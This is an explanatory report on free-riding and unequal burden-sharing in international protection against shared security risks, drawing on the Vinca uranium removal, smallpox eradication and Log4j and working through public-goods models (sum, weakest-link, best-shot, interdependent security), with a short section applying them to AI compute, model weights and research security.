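# Free-riding and unequal investment in international protection against shared security risks

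## What a shared security risk is, and why states are tempted to let others pay

A shared security risk is a danger whose likelihood or harm for one state depends on what other states do to prevent it. Examples include stolen bomb material, infectious disease and flaws in widely used software. Protection against such dangers tends to reach states that paid nothing towards it, so each government has a reason to let others pay. The general economic theory of this problem draws on Paul Samuelson, who described the features of a public good in 1954, and Mancur Olson, who explained in 1965 why groups with a common interest often fail to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* finds the same reasoning earlier, in David Hume and arguably in Plato. The problem is greater among states than among citizens because no government above the states can tax them.

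### A uranium store outside Belgrade

One such danger was a store of highly enriched uranium, the hardest ingredient of a nuclear bomb to obtain. For years, the Vinca Institute of Nuclear Sciences, on the edge of Belgrade in what was then Yugoslavia, kept just over 48 kilograms of it as unused fuel from an old reactor. Bleek (2003) reconstructed the story in *Project Vinca* from interviews with officials. The site had only a small number of armed guards. One international official recalled that in the mid- to late 1990s the director let underpaid workers clock in and leave at once for second jobs. The US government estimated that there was enough uranium for two and a half bombs, though it was barely enough for one bomb of the crude design that terrorists would most likely attempt.

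Nobody could say how likely a theft was. The uranium was in 5,046 small fuel pieces that together weighed more than 800 kilograms, and a thief would have had to separate it from aluminium, which a representative of a French nuclear firm called work for monks. Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, replied that the chemistry was in the open literature and the equipment was easy to get. One State Department official thought that others had exaggerated the threat for political purposes he approved of. Whatever the odds, the victims of a successful theft would probably have lived outside Yugoslavia.

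Yugoslavia was worried about the more than two tonnes of spent fuel on the same site, and it refused to give up the fresh uranium unless it got help with the spent fuel. The United States paid $720,000 for the fresh uranium and its transport, and about $1.8 million to two Russian institutes that flew the uranium out and processed it. American officials held at the time that they could not fund the spent-fuel work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American foundation, pledged up to $5 million for that work (*NTI Commits $5 Million To Help Secure Vulnerable Nuclear Weapons Material*, 2002), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, added about $2 million. The uranium left for Russia on 22 August 2002. The spent fuel followed years later, in an operation that the Nuclear Threat Initiative also helped to arrange.

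The week after the flight, the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *A Nuclear Weapon Just Waiting to Happen* pointed out that there was no binding global standard for how well states must guard such material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) still counts 22 countries with weapons-usable material, and its index shows security conditions deteriorating for the first time in the countries that bear most of the responsibility.

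### Public goods and free-riding

Safety from a bomb made with Vinca's uranium was a public good, meaning that nobody in the group could be excluded from it and one member's use did not reduce what was left for others. A government that gave nothing to the operation received the same protection as the one that paid for the aircraft. Free-riding means benefiting from protection that others pay for while contributing less than one's share of the benefit, or nothing.

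Suppose that ten states would each gain 3 from a security measure that costs 10. The total gain is 30, so the measure is worth having, but a state that paid for it alone would lose 7. If all ten split the cost, each pays 1 and comes out 2 ahead. But a state that expects the other nine to go ahead without it does better by paying nothing, because it then keeps the whole 3. If it expects them to hold back, its own 1 will not buy the measure anyway. All ten can reason this way, in which case none of them is protected. Hume observed that the size of the group matters. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows that the project will fail if he does not do his part, but in a group of a thousand, each will look for a pretext to leave the work to the rest.

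Within a country, the state solves much of this problem by force, taxing and conscripting people and jailing those who refuse. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett contrasts this with relations between countries, where the United Nations cannot tax and a government joins a treaty only if it chooses to. An arrangement among states therefore has to be one they want to keep.

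Free-riding needs no bad intent, and the free riders may not know that they are doing it. Log4j is a free piece of software that records what a computer system does, and programmers have built it into thousands of other products. In December 2021 the world learned of a flaw in it that let attackers take broad control of a machine. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the work of an American government panel, found that the flaw touched virtually every networked organisation, while the volunteers who write such software had few resources for security audits. Almost everybody had used the work and few had paid for its upkeep. The bill came later: one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. (Attackers exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, as far as the panel could tell from patchy reporting.)

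Four more terms need defining. A spillover is harm or benefit that one state's security choices pass on to others. Vinca's thin guard created a harmful spillover. The Log4j affair began with a helpful one, when a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the organisation that supports the software, giving users everywhere a chance to repair it. A transfer is money, equipment, training or access that one state gives another so that it will protect itself or join an agreement. The $720,000 was a transfer, and the foundation's money was in effect one too, although it did not come from a state. Defensive capacity means the money, skills, institutions and tools a state can use to protect itself. The organisations that coped best with the Log4j flaw already knew where they used the software and had staff who could act on it, but the panel found few such organisations.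 Exposure is the expected harm that remains after counting a state's own protection and that provided by others. American exposure to a theft at Vinca fell on the day the aircraft took off, although protection within the United States had not changed.

### Five ways in which states differ

States differ in at least five ways that make it harder to decide who should pay, and Vinca illustrates each.

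The most visible difference between states is wealth, and the gap was very large between the United States and a Yugoslavia just out of war and still under sanctions. States also differ in how much they value protection against a particular hazard. American officials cared most about removing the fresh uranium and less about the spent fuel. The Serbian science minister, Dragan Domazet, regarded the fresh uranium as a strategic asset and cared most about dealing with the spent fuel.

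States also differ in what a unit of protection costs them. The US Energy Department already ran a programme for diluting uranium at the Russian site that received the Vinca fuel, so Washington paid the programme's going rate, well below what the Russians had first asked. States' exposure to the risks differed too. American officials had the attacks of September 2001 fresh in mind, while Serbs lived next to the ageing spent fuel. Some states can also do tasks that others cannot. Yugoslav scientists packed the uranium in 20 hours instead of the planned five days, but the transport and the dilution plant were Russian. The United States was technically able to take the fuel itself, and had taken uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994, but officials in the Clinton administration judged that domestic politics ruled out doing so again.

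These differences need not go together. Suppose a disease threatens to kill 100 people a year in a rich state and 900 in a poor one, and a programme inside the poor state would stop it in both. The rich government will spend up to $5 million to prevent a death, so the programme is worth $500 million to it. The poor government can afford only $200,000 per death, so it values the programme at $180 million. Foreign contractors would charge $300 million. Local staff, on local wages, could do the work for $200 million, but the poor state has not trained any. Even if it had, it would not pay that lower price alone, whereas the rich state would pay the full $300 million. Benefit measured in money therefore depends on wealth as well as danger, and anyone who looked only at the sums offered would wrongly conclude that the poor state cared little about the disease.

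### States that will not contribute and states that cannot

When a state fails to provide protection, outsiders cannot tell from that failure alone whether it is unwilling or unable. The global campaign against smallpox, which eradicated the disease in the 1970s, involved both kinds of state. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, reports estimates, with 1967 as the base year, that eradication was worth $1.35 billion a year to the world, including at least $1 billion to developing countries. The poor countries where smallpox persisted had strong reason to eliminate it and paid two-thirds of the cost of doing so within their borders, but some lacked the means to finish. The rich countries had the means, and stood to save about $350 million a year on vaccinations and other costs. International assistance totalled $98 million over about ten years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent,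 the world's yearly benefit has a present value of $45 billion, 459 times the assistance. Even so, the voluntary part of the money was hard to raise. Barrett treats this as a puzzle, because his theory implies that neither the poor countries' part nor the rich countries' help should have been open to free-riding.

Unable and unwilling states need different remedies. An unable state needs a transfer, and a penalty will only make it poorer. It may need help before any agreement exists, because, as another chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume argues, most developing countries lack the capacity to take part in the negotiations, let alone carry out the results. Money may not help with an unwilling state. During the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, the Chinese authorities kept the disease secret, which deprived other countries of time to prepare. Training and equipment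 would not have prevented this. A duty to report, with some consequence for failing to do so, might have, but the health regulations then in force covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

In real cases, inability to pay is often mixed with unwillingness, and governments have an interest in blurring the difference. Yugoslavia could not pay to deal with its spent fuel, but it also used the nuclear material it held to bargain hard. The American side combined help with pressure. It made a late promise of a donors' conference and, by one participant's account, hinted that other aid depended on a quick signature. Officials still worried about the precedent, since a state that learns it can be paid for neglected uranium has less reason to secure its own. The United States also claimed that it could not pay. The foundation funded the spent fuel work because American officials had persuaded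 it that no government fund could legally do so. Bleek reports that State Department officials afterwards said they could have funded the work.

### Compute, model weights and research security

The same questions now arise over artificial intelligence, where three things are worth guarding and some states have begun to write agreements about them.

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months, which makes them a bottleneck. Because the chips are physical, a government can in principle count them and ask who buys them. A state that does not closely check its re-exports or who rents its data centres can supply a user whom other states are trying to keep out. It may earn money from the trade while any harm falls elsewhere.

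Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model without paying to train it. A model of 500 billion numbers, at two bytes each, fills one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Stealing the uranium at Vinca would have required a truck and left an empty shelf, but stealing weights leaves the original in place, perhaps with no sign of the theft, and nobody can retrieve the copies. The developer can't monitor how a stolen copy is used, and its new holder can retrain the model to drop its refusals. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one motivated person with AI assistance could do what once took teams of experts. That is a judgement about where the technology is heading, but if it is right, a badly secured data centre in one country endangers people in many others.

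Research security means protecting knowledge that is not yet public, such as training methods, code, data and unpublished results, against theft, covert transfer and pressure on the people who hold it. It is the hardest of the three to enforce, because researchers carry much of the knowledge in their heads and science depends on sharing it. Bunn made a similar point about research reactors, many of which are on university campuses with a tradition of openness. A leak also weakens the other protections. If a stolen method lets a laboratory train an equally capable model with half the chips, every state's chip controls become less effective.

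AI fits the theory less neatly than uranium does in one respect. Few governments wanted Vinca's fuel to reach terrorists, but a copied model or a diverted shipment of chips may harm one state and benefit another. A state that expects to benefit disputes that the protection is good for it, so it is not free-riding on a common protection. States therefore also have to settle how far they share the risk.

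### Kinds of evidence

Formal models can show which states would pay, and which would join a treaty, if governments weighed costs and benefits as the models assume, but researchers need observations to check whether governments do. In laboratory experiments, researchers can give players unequal sums or unequal risks and change one difference at a time, which they cannot do with states. However, volunteers playing for small sums are very different from finance ministry officials. Spending records cover real governments, but wealth, fear and influence tend to rise together, so a large contribution may have any of several causes. Countries also buy weapons and guards for reasons of their own.

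Surveys can show who has staff, tools and plans, as far as respondents know and admit what they lack. Close study of a single episode, such as Vinca, can show the order of offers and refusals, which totals conceal, but not how often events follow that pattern. The record on AI is short and consists mostly of cost estimates and the texts of signed or draft agreements. These texts show what governments promised, or what the drafters thought would hold states to a promise. Observers can judge compliance only later, from what the parties spend and guard.

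## Theory: who pays when states pool their protection

When states gain equally from a security measure, each has the same reason to leave the cost to the others. States rarely gain equally, and economists have a definite prediction about who pays when they don't. It dates from the 1960s, when many Americans complained that the United States was paying too much of NATO's costs. The European members were nearer the front line and less able to defend themselves alone, yet the smaller ones spent a lower share of their income on defence. Some observers attributed this to American moral superiority, while Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, looked for the reason in national interest.

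### How each state decides what to spend

Their model starts with one government deciding how much defence to buy. It keeps buying until one more unit would be worth only as much as the other goods it would have to give up. Defence that an ally provides works like a rise in income, because the government can now be as safe as before for less money. It will normally spend part of the saving on something else, so the more its allies provide, the less it buys. The alliance settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no government wants to change its own spending given what the others spend.

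In a simple model, two states, Big and Small, share a level of protection G. Each state's payoff is v ln G − x, where x is its own spending and v measures how much it values protection. Big's v is 10 and Small's is 4. Each extra unit of protection is worth less than the one before, because the natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as G grows. At the margin, a unit is worth v/G and costs 1. Payoffs have no natural zero, so only the differences between them matter.

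Let G be the two states' total spending. Alone, Big would buy 10 units, because the value it places on another unit, 10/G, falls to the unit cost of 1 when G is 10. Small alone would buy 4. If both bought these amounts, G would be 14 and another unit would be worth only 0.71 to Big and 0.29 to Small, so both would have reason to cut back. Big has no reason to cut further once the total falls to 10. Another unit is then worth only 0.4 to Small, still less than it costs, so Small keeps cutting until it spends nothing. In equilibrium, Big provides 10 and Small provides 0.

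That total is too small. At G = 10, another unit would cost 1 but be worth 1.4 to the two states together, 1 to Big and 0.4 to Small. They would do best jointly if they kept buying until (10 + 4)/G equals 1, at a total of 14. Olson and Zeckhauser make the general point that the sum of all the members' valuations of one more unit should equal its cost, but each member that buys stops when its own valuation equals that cost.

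The cost is also split unequally, with Big paying all of it but receiving 71 per cent of the benefit, as measured by v. Under what economists call the exploitation hypothesis, the member that values a pooled good most bears a share of the cost larger than its share of the benefit. The name is a little harsh, because Big is no worse off than it would be alone, buying 10 units either way for a payoff of 13.03. The whole gain from the alliance goes to Small, whose payoff rises from 1.55 to 9.21.

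"Big" here means the state that places the higher absolute value on protection, which need not be the one with the larger population or economy. If two allies had equal incomes, the one on the enemy's border, or the one more hostile to the enemy's ideology, would carry the disproportionate share. Olson and Zeckhauser used national income to test the prediction on NATO because it was the measure they had available.

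### Income effects, wartime and private benefits

Small's contribution falls to zero because the payoff formula leaves out income effects. In the example, Big stays just as willing to pay for protection however much it has already given up. Real governments become less willing as they give up more, which makes the burden less lopsided.

A second pair of states has the same tastes but incomes of 70 and 50. Each state's payoff is ln(money left for other uses) + ln G, where G is the total the two contribute. Each contributes until the money it has left equals G. The richer state pays 30 and the poorer pays 10, so G is 40 and each has 40 left. The poorer state no longer free-rides entirely, but it contributes 20 per cent of its income while the richer one contributes 43 per cent.

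Disproportion disappears in the special case where defence is what Olson and Zeckhauser call a "superior" good, meaning one on which a state spends the whole of any increase in its income. A state that receives free defence from an ally then does not cut its own. Olson and Zeckhauser thought this likely in all-out war or extreme insecurity, and they pointed to Britain between 1941 and 1944, which maintained or increased its war effort while the United States was adding more and more strength to the allied side. Even in this case, the total falls short of the joint optimum, because each ally ignores what its spending is worth to the others.

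Private national benefits ease both problems. Portugal raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola for purely national reasons, but those troops may also have added to NATO's strength. Allies who distrust one another likewise keep larger forces than the common enemy would justify. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that a loss of friendship among allies need not weaken an alliance, since larger forces may make up for poorer coordination.

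Allies can also change the incentives by agreeing on the share each will pay of every additional unit's cost. NATO did this for shared depots and pipelines. If Big pays 10/14 of the cost of each unit and Small pays 4/14, both want 14 units, so the shortage disappears.

But Small has no reason to sign. Paying 4 for 14 units gives it a payoff of 6.56, well below the 9.21 it gets by free-riding on Big's 10. Small would pay at most 1.35 to raise protection from 10 units to 14, and Big would accept no less than 0.64 from it. A payment between those amounts benefits both states, but Big still pays at least 90 per cent of the total cost.

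### Why small allies bargain from strength

Olson and Zeckhauser thought that the smaller ally usually has the advantage in bargaining over who pays, even though the larger one can threaten to withdraw. The large state values the alliance's forces more, so it would lose more by carrying out the threat. It also has less to gain, because a small ally can add only a little to the total, whereas a small ally that holds out successfully gets a large addition. Alliance treaties usually bind the members to defend each other without settling who pays, so a large state that signs one gives up its strongest bargaining tool. Even without a treaty, it would hurt itself by letting a friendly neighbour fall to a common enemy. Olson and Zeckhauser added that some threats are too dangerous to carry out even once. If the United States had cut its defence spending to nothing to teach its allies a lesson, it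 might never have had the chance to enjoy the savings.

All this depends on Big being unable to commit in advance to spending nothing. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, studied the same problem among programmers and system administrators whose combined efforts keep a computer system running, and he asked what happens if one of them moves first. If Big could irrevocably commit to spending nothing, Small would supply 4 units for itself. Big would enjoy them free for a payoff of 13.86, which is better than the 13.03 it gets by paying for 10. Big would then be exploiting Small, and protection would fall from 10 units to 4. When both states decide at the same time, Small has no reason to believe that Big would spend nothing. The exploitation hypothesis is therefore partly a claim about credibility, and Olson and Zeckhauser's arguments explain why a large ally would have trouble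 making such a commitment.

Varian's model also allows costs to differ between members. Under the sum rule, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost provides all the protection, even if another member could provide it at a lower cost. If Small could produce protection at half of Big's cost, its ratio would be 8, which is below Big's 10, so Big would still provide everything, at twice what Small would spend.

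### Where the three rules come from

So far, the level of protection has been the sum of the two states' efforts. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had been taking this for granted. He imagined a low-lying island whose inhabitants each build a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the height of that dike determines how safe everyone is. He called this the weakest-link rule. Under his best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts, as when several people pursue a single prize and one success is enough for all. Economists call any rule for combining individual efforts, including the ordinary sum, an aggregation rule.

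Varian illustrates all three with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the total work put into one wall, the height of the wall at its lowest point, or the height of the tallest of several walls.

Different rules can apply to different tasks in countering the same threat. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, by Chowdhury and Topolyan, gives the example of terrorism. When intelligence agencies try to uncover a terrorist network, the best-shot rule applies, because a breakthrough by any one of them helps them all. When the same agencies guard against attacks, the weakest-link rule applies, because the terrorists need only one agency to fail.

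### The weakest-link rule

Under the weakest-link rule, the common level reaches G only if Big and Small each spend G on their own territory. If one stops at 3, the other will match it but go no further, because a fourth unit would be wasted. Any common level from 0 to 4 is therefore an equilibrium. Above 4, Small would rather spend less, and Big cannot keep the common level from falling because the lower of the two efforts sets it.

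Neither state is free-riding in any of these equilibria, because a state that did less than the other would lower its own protection too. Both can still remain at a low level if each expects the other to do little. Hirshleifer thought it reasonable to expect the states to reach the best equilibrium, which here is 4. Varian shows that 4 is the only outcome if one state moves first and the other can see its choice.

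But 4 is less than the two would choose together, because their joint payoff, 14 ln G − 2G, is highest when G is 7. Small will not go to 7 at its own expense, so Big has a reason to pay for part of Small's protection.

| Arrangement | Level | Big pays | Small pays | Big's payoff | Small's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays for itself | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9.86 | 1.55 |
| Big covers Small's cost above 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 10.09 | 2.44 |
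| Each pays for itself at the joint optimum | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12.46 | 0.78 |
| Bargain at the joint optimum | 7 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 10.26 | 2.98 |

If Big covers Small's cost above 4, it pays for two units, one at home and one abroad, each time it raises the common level by one. It stops when 10/G equals 2, at a level of 5. Both states gain, even though Big acts only in its own interest. Big stops short of 7 because it ignores what the extra protection is worth to Small. If the two states bargain, they can agree on a level of 7, with Big paying 9.2 and Small 4.8, and both do better than under Big's one-sided offer. Any payment by Small between about 4.64 and 5.35 would also work, so they still have to negotiate the split.

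Transfers can bring back free-riding. Big would want a level of 5 even if Small spent nothing, and would then have to pay all 10 units of cost. Small's payoff would then be 6.44, compared with 2.44 if it pays its own 4. Small therefore gains by looking poorer or less concerned than it is, unless Big can stick to its offer to pay only for what lies above 4. American officials had a similar worry about paying Yugoslavia for the uranium at Vinca. Hidden information can cause inefficiency even without transfers. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*, Barbieri and Malueg assume that each participant alone knows what protection costs it, and find that even the best equilibrium is inefficient.

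Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule. This holds for states that are much alike, but not for Big and Small, which provide 4 of the optimal 7 under the weakest-link rule and 10 of the optimal 14 under the sum rule. If both states instead value protection at 7, each wants a level of 7 under the weakest-link rule, which is also the joint optimum, so there is no shortage. Under the sum rule they provide 7 in total when they should provide 14. Inequality therefore reduces the shortage under the sum rule, because the state that values protection most determines the total, but worsens it under the weakest-link rule, because the state that values protection least determines the level.

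The effect of group size also depends on the rule. If ten Smalls join one Big under the sum rule, the total stays at 10 while the joint optimum rises to 50. Under the weakest-link rule, they can reach 4, against an optimum of about 4.5. But Varian notes that if members' costs differ at random, a larger group is more likely to contain one very weak member, so weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow.

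Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an anxious islander in the dike story can build right round his own land, including an inner wall facing his neighbour. He then has whatever protection he is willing to pay for, and his neighbour also benefits by having one side fewer to build. The strict weakest-link rule therefore applies only where nobody can build that inner wall.

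### The best-shot rule

Under the best-shot rule, G equals the larger of the two efforts, and the smaller one is wasted. In the familiar equilibrium, Big provides 10 and Small provides nothing. In a second equilibrium, Small provides 4 and Big free-rides on it. Big could raise G to 10 by providing that much itself, but it doesn't because its payoff would fall from 13.86 to 13.03.

This is the more damaging outcome, since the joint optimum under the best-shot rule is 14, provided by either state alone. Big accepts Small's 4 only if it values protection less than about 2.72 times as much as Small does, and here the ratio is 2.5. Chowdhury and Topolyan find a comparable limit in their model of contests between groups, where the member of a best-shot group that values the prize most may leave the work to another member that values it at least a quarter as much. Varian treats the best-shot case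 as equivalent to the sum and concludes that the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost will provide. For Big and Small that is one of two possible outcomes, and the theory does not determine which will occur.

Each state would rather wait for the other to provide, but the difference is far larger for Small, which gets 9.21 if Big provides and 1.55 if it has to provide for itself. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is worse under the best-shot rule than under the sum rule, and in this example the second equilibrium is the reason.

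### Weaker links and better shots

Few real dangers follow the extreme rules exactly. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that milder versions are more common. The smallest effort matters most for a weaker-link good, but larger efforts still help somewhat. Their examples include pest eradication, protection against computer viruses and the enforcement of treaties against smuggling. A better-shot good depends most on the largest effort, but the second-largest is still useful. Sabin's polio vaccine, for example, brought benefits even though Salk's already existed.

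They work through cases in which two identical countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. In one weaker-link case, a single unit from one country gives each country a benefit of 2. Adding a second unit raises this benefit to 4 if it comes from the other country, but only to 3 if it comes from the same one. Every pair of matching contributions is an equilibrium, as under the strict rule, but so are four unequal pairs. In two of these, one country gives nothing and benefits from its neighbour's single unit. In the other two, one country gives 1 unit while its neighbour gives 2, which they call easy-riding.

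The result depends on how quickly extra protection loses its value. When Arce and Sandler change the benefits so that the first unit is worth 3 and later ones mostly add less, the matching equilibria disappear, leaving only the two in which one country gives nothing. Both countries would be better off if each gave 2, but neither will. States may therefore be tempted to free-ride even when a danger looks like a weakest-link problem. Their better-shot example has some equilibria with complete free-riding and others with easy-riding, in which the lesser contributor does as well as it would by giving nothing and the leader does better.

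Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, cover all these cases with one formula, which, leaving aside weights for individual members, is: G = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ). Setting ρ = 1 gives the sum rule. The formula approaches the weakest-link rule as ρ falls without limit and the best-shot rule as ρ rises without limit. When ρ is below 1, there is a single equilibrium under standard assumptions about preferences, while above 1 there are typically several.

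The formula also casts doubt on Hirshleifer's expectation that states will settle on the best weakest-link equilibrium. Very close to the weakest-link end, Big and Small make almost equal efforts. A small increase by either one raises G by only a fraction of that increase, and the two states' fractions add up to 1. Big stops when its fraction is G/10 and Small when its fraction is G/4, so G/10 + G/4 = 1, and G is about 2.9, not 4. Cornes and Hartley find that, in general, approaching the weakest-link case this way does not lead to the equilibrium that is best for everyone. They also note that experiments have not supported Hirshleifer's expectation.

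### When moving money between states changes nothing

Under the sum rule, giving money to a state that spends it on protection often does not raise the total. Peter Warr found this in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised it in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Under their neutrality result, a small redistribution of money among states that all contribute leaves the total unchanged.

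The two states with incomes of 70 and 50, which contribute 30 and 10, show why. If the richer state gives 5 to the poorer, the poorer spends it all on protection, raising its contribution to 15, but the richer cuts its own by the same amount, to 25. The total is still 40, and each state still has 40 left for everything else. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, state that this result requires both donor and recipient to be contributors, and no state to lose as much as it was contributing. They also show that contributors with the same tastes end up equally well off despite their unequal incomes, and that each is indifferent about which of them receives any extra income.

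The result fails when the set of contributors changes. If the poorer state gives up 20, leaving incomes of 90 and 30, it stops contributing, the richer one pays 45 alone, and the total rises from 40 to 45. The result also fails when money moves from states that contribute nothing to one that does, and such a transfer can benefit everybody. If ten non-contributors each give 1 to a single contributor that spends half of any extra income on protection, each of the ten receives 5 more units of protection for its 1. They would have to act together, since each would prefer to leave the gift to the other nine.

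Neutrality also fails when the model is relaxed. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture notes, mentions two ways this can happen. Contributors may take satisfaction in giving itself, which economists call warm glow, or they may benefit more from their own contribution than from anyone else's. In either case, a donor does not regard the recipient's spending as a perfect substitute for its own. Another condition for neutrality is that a unit of protection costs every contributor the same. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality fails even among identical countries when they consider how their contributions affect the prices of other goods. In a separate paper on private information, Barbieri and Malueg find that an outside contribution can reduce the members' own contributions by less than its full amount, by the same amount or by more.

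These conditions are so strict that exact neutrality must be rare among real states. Even when they aren't met, a transfer to a fellow contributor under the sum rule tends to replace part of what the donor would have spent itself. This offset doesn't occur under the weakest-link rule, where Big's transfer pays for a part of the defences that Big's own spending cannot reach and raises the common level from 4 to 5.

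### Where free-riding is the main problem, and where inability is

Suppose now that Small is too poor to spend more than 1. Under the sum rule nothing changes, because Small was already contributing nothing and Big still provides 10. Under the best-shot rule Small's poverty helps. Big will not settle for a protection level of 1, so the equilibrium in which it free-rides on Small disappears. Free-riding is the main problem under these two rules. States with the money and skill to provide more protection hold back because others will provide it, or because they do not count what their neighbours would gain. A state's inability to contribute matters only if that state would otherwise have provided the protection.

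Under the weakest-link rule, the common level drops from 4 to 1, and nothing Big spends at home can raise it. Small's inability to pay is now the main problem, and Big has its own reasons to solve it. By paying for 4 of Small's 5 units as well as its own 5, Big raises its payoff from −1 to 7.09. A Small that could afford more but cared less than Big about the danger would also hold the level down, but only to 4. Weaker-link dangers combine the two problems, since the poorest state still limits everyone's protection the most and the others can again gain by leaving the work to a neighbour.

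## Theory: when a state can protect itself alone

In the earlier examples, Big and Small could buy only protection that benefited both. Most governments also spend money on their own safety, whatever their neighbours do. The result then depends on how much a danger in one state can still threaten another, and on whether it is cheaper to stop that danger at its source or at one's own border.

### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

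Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished self-protection, which is spending that makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which is spending that makes a loss smaller. Posting a guard at a uranium store is self-protection. Stockpiling medicines is self-insurance, because it limits the harm once an epidemic has begun. If there is a 0.2 chance of losing 100, the expected loss is 20, and halving either the chance or the size of the loss cuts the expected loss to 10. Individuals can also buy insurance on the market, but a country usually can't.

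Ihori, McGuire and Nakagawa (2013), in *International Security, Multiple Public Good Provisions, and The Exploitation Hypothesis*, replaced the single public good of Olson and Zeckhauser's theory with two, self-protection and self-insurance, which two allies share. The allies' combined self-protection makes a bad event less likely, and their combined self-insurance reduces what each loses if it happens. Under the common assumption that people mind a given gamble less as they grow richer, a loss of fixed size troubles a rich country less than a poor one, so the rich country buys less self-insurance.

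This can reverse the exploitation hypothesis. In one simulation, two allies each start with an income of 40 and a potential loss of 10. When the first ally's income rises to 60, it stops paying for self-protection and cuts its self-insurance from 1.79 units to 0.52. The second ally, still at 40, spends more on both and ends slightly worse off. In another simulation, the first ally's potential loss doubles to 20 as its income rises to 60, and it then provides everything. In this model, the country with more to lose bears the burden, and that country is not always the richer one.

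Ihori and colleagues argue that their model fits NATO's history better than the older theory does. When they simulate the end of the Cold War as a fall in the potential loss, the large ally's spending drops from 11.6 to 5.7 per cent of its income. American military spending did fall, from 6.0 per cent of national income in the late 1980s to 4.6 per cent in the early 1990s. The small ally's share rises in the simulation from 0.4 to 1.0 per cent, but every smaller NATO member in their table cut its share. The simulation shows that the split can matter, but it is weak evidence that the split explains how NATO's members changed their spending.

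### The interdependent security game

In December 1988 a bomb in a checked bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag had travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to London, and nobody inspected it at either of the last two airports. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this kind of danger as a game. Each airline decides whether to screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines.

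The players can also be states. A state that has not invested in security has a chance p of a loss that starts at home. Investing costs c and eliminates that risk. A neighbour that has not invested adds a spillover risk q, which the state's own investment cannot reduce. The loss is L wherever it starts, and a second failure does not increase it, just as a second bomb adds no loss once an aircraft has been destroyed.

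| What the two states do | Expected cost to the first state | With p = q = 0.2 and L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both invest | c | c |
| Only the first invests | c + qL | c + 20 |
| Only the second invests | pL | 20 |
| Neither invests | pL + (1 − p)qL | 36 |

If the second state invests, the first compares c with 20, so investing is worthwhile when c is below pL. If the second does not invest, the first compares c + 20 with 36, so investing is worthwhile only when c is below 16, or p(1 − q)L. The thresholds differ by pqL, here 4, because there is a 4 per cent chance that danger would come from both directions, in which case the first state's precautions would not prevent the loss.

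A state with a cost below 16 therefore invests whatever its neighbour does, which makes investing its dominant strategy. A state with a cost above 20 never invests, and one with a cost between 16 and 20 invests only if its neighbour does. If both states have a cost of 18, they may both invest and pay 18 each, or both hold back and face an expected loss of 36 each. If both are holding back, neither will start investing alone, because its total expected cost would rise to 38.

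Here an ally's spending gives a state more reason to spend, whereas in the pooled models it gave a state less. A donor can therefore get both states to invest by paying one of them just over 2. Once that state invests, the other finds it worthwhile to follow, and the donor can stop paying. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the smallest coalition able to tip everyone else into investing is also the cheapest.

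If both states' costs lie between 20 and 36, neither invests, although both would be better off if both did. If each state's cost is 22, for example, each expects to lose 36, when both could have invested and paid 22 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so one state's investment would not tip the other into investing.

The number of neighbours matters too, but how much depends on the danger. A bomb in a suitcase can reach only one airline, so each extra airline makes it less likely that the bag will reach any particular one, whereas a computer virus can reach every machine on a network. A state with ten unprotected neighbours will still invest in protection if the cost is below about 16.3 for a danger that behaves like the suitcase bomb, but only below 2.1 for one that behaves like the virus. As the number of unprotected neighbours grows without limit, the threshold for the virus falls to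 zero.

### One rich state and one poor one

Identical players always end up making the same choice in Kunreuther and Heal's game, but players with different costs may choose differently. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to players that differ from one another.

Suppose security costs a rich state 10 and a poor state 22, perhaps because the poor state has to import equipment and train staff from scratch. The other numbers stay the same. The rich state invests, because 10 is less than the 16 it saves even if the poor state doesn't invest. The poor state doesn't invest, because it would pay 22 to save 20. The rich state's expected cost is then 30, which is its own spending of 10 plus the spillover of 20. The poor state's expected cost is 20, down from the 36 it would face if neither invested, because the rich state's precautions protect it from spillover.

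A transfer of just over 2 changes the poor state's decision, because it now pays slightly less than 20 of its own money to remove an expected loss of 20. The rich state avoids its own expected loss of 20, so its total cost falls from 30 to about 12. Nearly the whole gain goes to the rich state, which would accept any transfer below 20, so the poor state has good reason to hold out for more.

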